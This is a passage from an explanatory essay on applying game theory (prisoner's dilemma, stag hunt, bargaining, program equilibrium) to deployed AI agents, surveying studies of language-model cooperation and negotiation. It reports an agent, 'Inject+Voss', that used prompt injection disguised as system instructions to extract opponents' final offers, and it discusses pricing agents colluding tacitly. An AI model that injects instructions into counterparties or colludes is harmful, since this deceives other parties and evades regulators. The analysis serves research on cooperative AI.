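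Cooperation and welfare can conflict even when there is only one optimiser. An institution that pays for as much cooperation as possible can overspend even if it predicts every player's response correctly. It is maximising cooperation instead of welfare, which is the ordinary form of Goodhart's law.

Collusion fits Manheim's definition of a multi-agent failure least well, because he requires that an agent harm its own outcome because of what other agents do, whereas colluding firms improve theirs. He also leaves out cases where agents coordinate to manipulate a system. Collusion meets his definition only if the regulator is one of the agents. According to Calvano and colleagues, competition policy typically targets explicit agreements, so regulators treat the absence of an agreement as a sign of competition. Pricing agents can make that sign unreliable without trying to deceive anyone. A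 developer who checked only whether the agents were serving their owners would find nothing wrong.

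## How far do the results carry over to deployed AI agents?

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan (2026). These agents are not given a table of the four payoffs that define a prisoner's dilemma. Axelrod (2000) wrote that specifying a game requires specifying the players, their choices, the outcomes those choices jointly produce, and the payoffs. Real dealings can differ from the iterated prisoner's dilemma in all four. Software agents can also do things the game leaves out, such as reading each other's code.

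*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The prisoner's dilemma is mainly a model of conflict. Agents can also fail when none of them would gain by exploiting another, and modeling those failures requires a different game.

### When the problem is trust

If T falls from 5 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, the haulage game becomes a stag hunt, named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a hare alone but a stag only together. If the other agent cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Cooperating is therefore better when q is above one half, and the only reason to defect is doubt that the other agent will cooperate.

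Repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. If a firm has to choose between deploying Tit for Tat and Always Defect at δ = 0.9, Tit for Tat is the better choice if its partner has more than a 1/17 chance of also playing Tit for Tat, the threshold calculated earlier. Clustering helps reciprocators cross that threshold, so it can help in a stag hunt too.

Retaliation is less useful in a stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting against a cooperator earns less than cooperating, so there is no temptation for retaliation to deter. Retaliation also does more damage. Two Tit for Tat players that take turns defecting average 1 point a round, no better than mutual defection, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma they average 2.5. If an agent defected because it doubted that its partner would cooperate, it needs reassurance, and a defection in reply confirms its doubt.

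Talking should help agents cooperate, since an agent that expects its partner to cooperate wants to cooperate as well. But Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a promise to cooperate may carry no information. At these payoffs, even an agent that plans to defect has a reason to promise cooperation, because it earns 2 points if its partner cooperates and 1 if its partner defects.

### When agents disagree about what is fair

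In a bargaining problem, both agents want to cooperate but prefer different ways of doing it. Suppose a large haulage firm and a small one can pool their information under plan A or plan B, and pooling fails unless both follow the same plan. The table gives the large firm's points first.

| | Small firm follows A | Small firm follows B |
|---|---|---|
| Large firm follows A | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Large firm follows B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

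Plan A gives the higher total payoff, while plan B gives more to the worse-off firm. Tossing a coin between them gives the firms average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 points, which maximises the product of the two, another standard measure of a fair bargain. If each agent follows a different principle, both firms get nothing, even though neither agent has tried to exploit the other.

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) used these payoffs to test agents that had trained separately. Some agents used LOLA, and others used a version of Tit for Tat that learns a policy to maximise a chosen measure of joint welfare and, where it can, punishes departures from that policy. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, the agents generally cooperated when they met. In two bargaining games, they did slightly worse if they had learned the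 same idea of joint welfare, and much worse if they had learned different ones.

Reciprocity sometimes made the problem worse. In a bargaining version of the Coin Game, the Tit for Tat agents punished the other agent for some moves that they classified as defections, even though it was only pursuing a different standard of fairness.

Stastny and colleagues also built agents that accept several standards and switch at random when a partner seems to follow another one. These agents failed to coordinate only if they had no standard in common. If both haulage agents accept both plans and pick at random, they fail to match only once on average before they agree. But accepting both plans also makes an agent easier to exploit. It will end up with plan B whenever its partner insists on B, which gives the large firm 2 points instead of 4.

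This problem is easy to miss in the prisoner's dilemma because the symmetric payoffs make equal treatment the obvious outcome. The folk theorem also allows unequal arrangements, but most experiments give agents little reason to bargain over them.

### Criticism of the lessons from Tit for Tat

Axelrod attributed Tit for Tat's success to four qualities: it was nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. The game theorist Ken Binmore, reviewing Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, rejected most of this list. When Linster repeated Axelrod's evolutionary simulation, a mixture of strategies survived, and Tit for Tat made up only just over a sixth of it. Across all possible starting mixtures of the same 63 programs, Tit for Tat became the most common strategy only about a quarter of the time.

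Forgiveness did not do well in another of Linster's simulations, which started with every strategy that needs at most two internal states. Grim Trigger, which never forgives a defection, usually ended up with more than half the population. Niceness failed in much longer simulations by Probst, where the eventual winners started by defecting and cooperated only if their opponent had also started by defecting. The simplest strategy of this type is Win-Stay, Lose-Shift with an opening defection. Binmore argues that even the lesson about retaliation applies only to pairs, because in a larger group someone other than the victim can punish a cheat.

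These criticisms are convincing against Tit for Tat as a recipe. They are less convincing against reciprocity in general, because Grim Trigger and Probst's winners also base their cooperation on what the other player does. Hoffmann (2000), in *Twenty Years on*, reviewed two decades of simulations and found that conditional cooperation evolved with many kinds of agents, starting populations, matching rules and learning processes, and when agents made mistakes. Defection also evolved in some of the simulations.

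Hoffmann adds that, for cooperation, agents need enough memory to reciprocate but not enough to recognise the last round. A language model with a round counter in its prompt can recognise the last round, although such models often cooperate anyway.

Nearly all of these simulations used some form of the prisoner's dilemma, so they can't show that reciprocity works in other games. The folk theorem is a better argument that it does, because it covers repeated games in general. Patient agents can also use conditional responses to sustain agreements in bargaining. But the designer of such an agent has to decide what counts as a breach and how strongly to respond, and Tit for Tat specifies neither outside a game with two moves.

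### When there are more than two players

Suppose six firms play the public goods game described earlier, in which a shared fund doubles each 1-point contribution. Each firm gets 2 points if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does, while a lone defector gets 2.67. If all the firms permanently stop contributing after any defection, the Grim Trigger formula gives a threshold of δ = 0.4 for six firms and 0.49 for 64, so a large group doesn't rule out cooperation in theory.

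The threat is hard to use in practice because it punishes everyone. Mistakes also trigger it more often in larger groups. If each firm makes the wrong move 1% of the time, at least one mistake occurs in 2% of rounds with two firms, 6% with six and 47% with 64. The firms could agree to continue as long as at least 60 of the 64 contribute, but then up to four can defect without consequences.

Binmore describes a way to punish only the player that cheated. Two of three players meet in each round while the third watches. If one cheats, whoever meets it next defects against it. This works only if players deal with each other in pairs, can identify the cheat, and don't mistake its punisher for another cheat.

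In Huynh and colleagues' six-player game, language models contributed to a shared pool, and a group that missed its target risked losing its savings. Each player could see what the others had each contributed, but could respond only by changing its own contribution.

The experiment also mixed different models in one group. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed exactly its share, 2 units a round. Qwen3-235B typically did the same for nine rounds and then contributed nothing in the last. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target, while groups with five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

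Suppose five players contribute their full share of 20 units, one contributes 18, and the risk of losing everything is 90%. The group fails, and the player that held back 2 units expects to keep 2.2 instead of 20, while the others expect to keep 2 each. They can't retaliate because the game is over. Groups made up mostly of Claude Haiku 4.5 had a safety margin that could absorb such a shortfall, because the model tended to contribute slightly more than its share.

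Huynh and colleagues also paired each model with five scripted players. The models made the most profitable choices in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of these the best choice was an equal share. Qwen did the opposite of reciprocating. It contributed about 30 of its 40 units when the other players contributed nothing, even though the group could never reach the target, and about 20 when the others were as generous as possible.

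Some of this waste may come from arithmetic errors, because the prompts didn't show the running total. Each condition had only ten games, and the study covered one model from each of five developers. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a model that reciprocates with one partner will behave similarly in a group.

### When agents can read each other's code

Programs can sometimes read each other's code before they act, whereas people usually can't inspect each other's intentions. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

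A program can be written to cooperate if the other program's text is identical to its own and to defect otherwise. If both haulage firms submit this program for a single day, both agents cooperate and each firm earns 3 points. If one firm submits anything else, the other firm's program defects, and the firm that switched earns at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a one-round game, where neither firm can retaliate later.

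This equilibrium is fragile because the program compares text and ignores behaviour. An extra space or a renamed variable makes two otherwise identical programs defect. Two Always Defect programs are also still in equilibrium, so the firms have to coordinate on a cooperative program.

Later researchers designed programs that don't need identical text. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues described one in 2014 that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler method in 2019. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, and each earlier one then copies that move. At the haulage payoffs, ε can be at most 1/3, the same limit as for Generous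 Tit for Tat, because a defector again gains 2 points and risks losing 3.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could take part in such games. They first showed models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code's class names gave no clues, and 84% when almost every name in the code was meaningless.

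Those scores show that models can follow the logic of a program. But Tit for Tat, Grim Trigger and Always Cooperate all behave the same way in this test, so a model can score well even if it can't identify which programs would retaliate. Even at 88% accuracy, two agents making independent errors would both interpret each other correctly in only 77% of encounters.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs for ten stages of ten rounds each. Before each stage, each copy could see its opponent's previous program. Some copies had instructions to cooperate, some to deceive and some only to maximise their points. Programs made the most use of their opponent's code in the first stage. In the prisoner's dilemma, later programs were simpler and relied on past moves, much like Tit for Tat.

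When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the resulting scores to simulate selection among the instructions, either the cooperative or the deceptive instruction could take over in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, the instruction to maximise points prevailed. Access to code therefore didn't guarantee cooperation, and it may not have caused the cooperation that did arise, because ten rounds of play also allow ordinary reciprocity.

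A deployed agent is harder to inspect than these programs. The behaviour of a language model depends on billions of weights, and reading them doesn't reveal what the model will do. The agent's partner would also need proof that the code it was shown is the code that will run.

*Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 working draft by Clifton and Riché, applies a similar idea to agents that are still learning. The agents' owners choose learning algorithms instead of moves. If each agent can verify that the other is following the agreed algorithm, and punishes departures from it for a limited time, cooperation can be an equilibrium between the owners. If agents can't verify this, they have to infer it from behaviour. In Clifton and Riché's tests on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, agents that inferred it statistically cooperated with each other but ended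 in mutual defection with an independent learner.

A binding contract removes the need to inspect an agent's reasoning. If a firm loses more than 2 points for each vague report, an accurate report is the better choice whatever the other agent does. But someone still has to detect the vague reports and enforce the penalty.

### When agents negotiate

Agents that can talk have more options than cooperating and defecting. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026) reports a competition modelled on Axelrod's tournaments. People from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which held 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, the agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. A language model rated each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness).

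Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones in the rental and job negotiations, and dominant agents earned more. For example, a hypothetical warm agent that reaches a deal in 90% of negotiations and gets 5 points from each deal averages 4.5 points per negotiation. An agent that gets 7 points from each deal does worse if it reaches a deal in fewer than 64% of negotiations.

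An agent called "The Art of the Deal" was instructed to win ruthlessly. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to gain much for itself. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", combined warmth with dominance. It was prompted to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal, and it did well.

Vaccaro and colleagues see their results as strong support for Axelrod's finding that nice strategies succeed, but the parallel is looser than they suggest. A nice strategy never defects first, while a warm agent may still exploit what its partner tells it. Each negotiation was also a single encounter, so agents couldn't reward or punish each other in a later one. The closest link to the repeated game is that agents could walk away, which put ruthless agents at a disadvantage.

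The advantage of warmth may also depend on the circumstances. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), statistical agents gained the most in multi-player bargaining games by making aggressive offers, although other players often rejected those offers. A rejection probably does less harm when the agent can make another offer than when the negotiation ends.

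Language models may also be poor at judging their own bargaining power. *LLM Rationalis* compared four models with human negotiators and found that the models took extreme positions regardless of their leverage, while the humans adapted.

Agents that converse can also be attacked in a way that has no counterpart in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent called "Inject+Voss" used prompt injection, sending its opponents messages that looked like system instructions and asked them to list their offers, including their final one. This made it one of the best agents at gaining value for itself, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left on its opponents. That impression would matter more if opponents could remember the agent and refuse to deal with it again.

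### Copies, updates and shared models

A player in the iterated game stays the same player throughout, but an AI agent's owner can replace it overnight or run a thousand copies of it. Retaliation can still work, because the owner loses points whichever version is running, but only if partners record past moves by owner and keep those records when they replace their own agents.

Suppose one of the haulage firms uses Tit for Tat, and each day there is a chance u that it loses its record of the previous day. This has the same effect as forgiving a vague report with probability u, so the limit for Generous Tit for Tat applies. At δ = 0.9, the other firm gains by sending a vague report once u is above about 26%. Occasional lost records therefore do little harm to cooperation between patient firms, but an agent that starts every day with an empty memory can't deter vague reports.

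An update also makes an agent's good record less informative about how it will behave. A firm could earn trust with one version of its agent and exploit that trust with the next. Its partners could treat each major update as a new agent and repeat the two days of hazing. If updates came every 30 days, the repeated hazing would reduce the points from cooperation by about 4%.

If many copies of an agent follow the same policy, one partner's experience is useful to all the others. Suppose ten partners share their records, and each retaliates once whenever any of them receives a vague report. A firm that gains 2 points by deceiving one partner then loses 27 the next day, after discounting. It loses just as much if an accurate report arrives garbled, so shared records make forgiveness more important.

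Two firms may also use the same model, which makes their agents' moves correlated. Suppose the shared model gives both agents the same move with probability c, and otherwise the partner cooperates half the time regardless of what the agent does. In a one-round game, agents that cooperate then average more points than agents that defect if c is above 3/7, or about 43%. For perfect copies in identical situations, c is 1, so the agents either both cooperate or both defect.

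Researchers disagree about whether this gives an agent a reason to cooperate. Binmore calls it a fallacy to infer from the players' symmetry that cooperation is rational in a one-round game, because one player's choice doesn't change the other's. Others reply that an agent should consider what its choice reveals about its copy's. A developer who sets the policy for both agents doesn't have to settle this argument, because the developer's decision causes both moves. The developer only has to compare 3 points each for mutual cooperation with 1 point each for mutual defection.

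Correlation can also make failures worse. When all six players in Huynh and colleagues' game were copies of Qwen, almost all of them contributed nothing in the last round, and the groups reached the target in only 2% of games. Good results from a group of copies can be misleading, because six Gemini players that each follow a fixed rule produce the same record as six that adjust to one another. The difference appears only when a different model joins the group. Copies also share weaknesses, so a prompt injection that works on one firm's negotiator is likely to work on the negotiator of every other firm that runs the same model with similar instructions.
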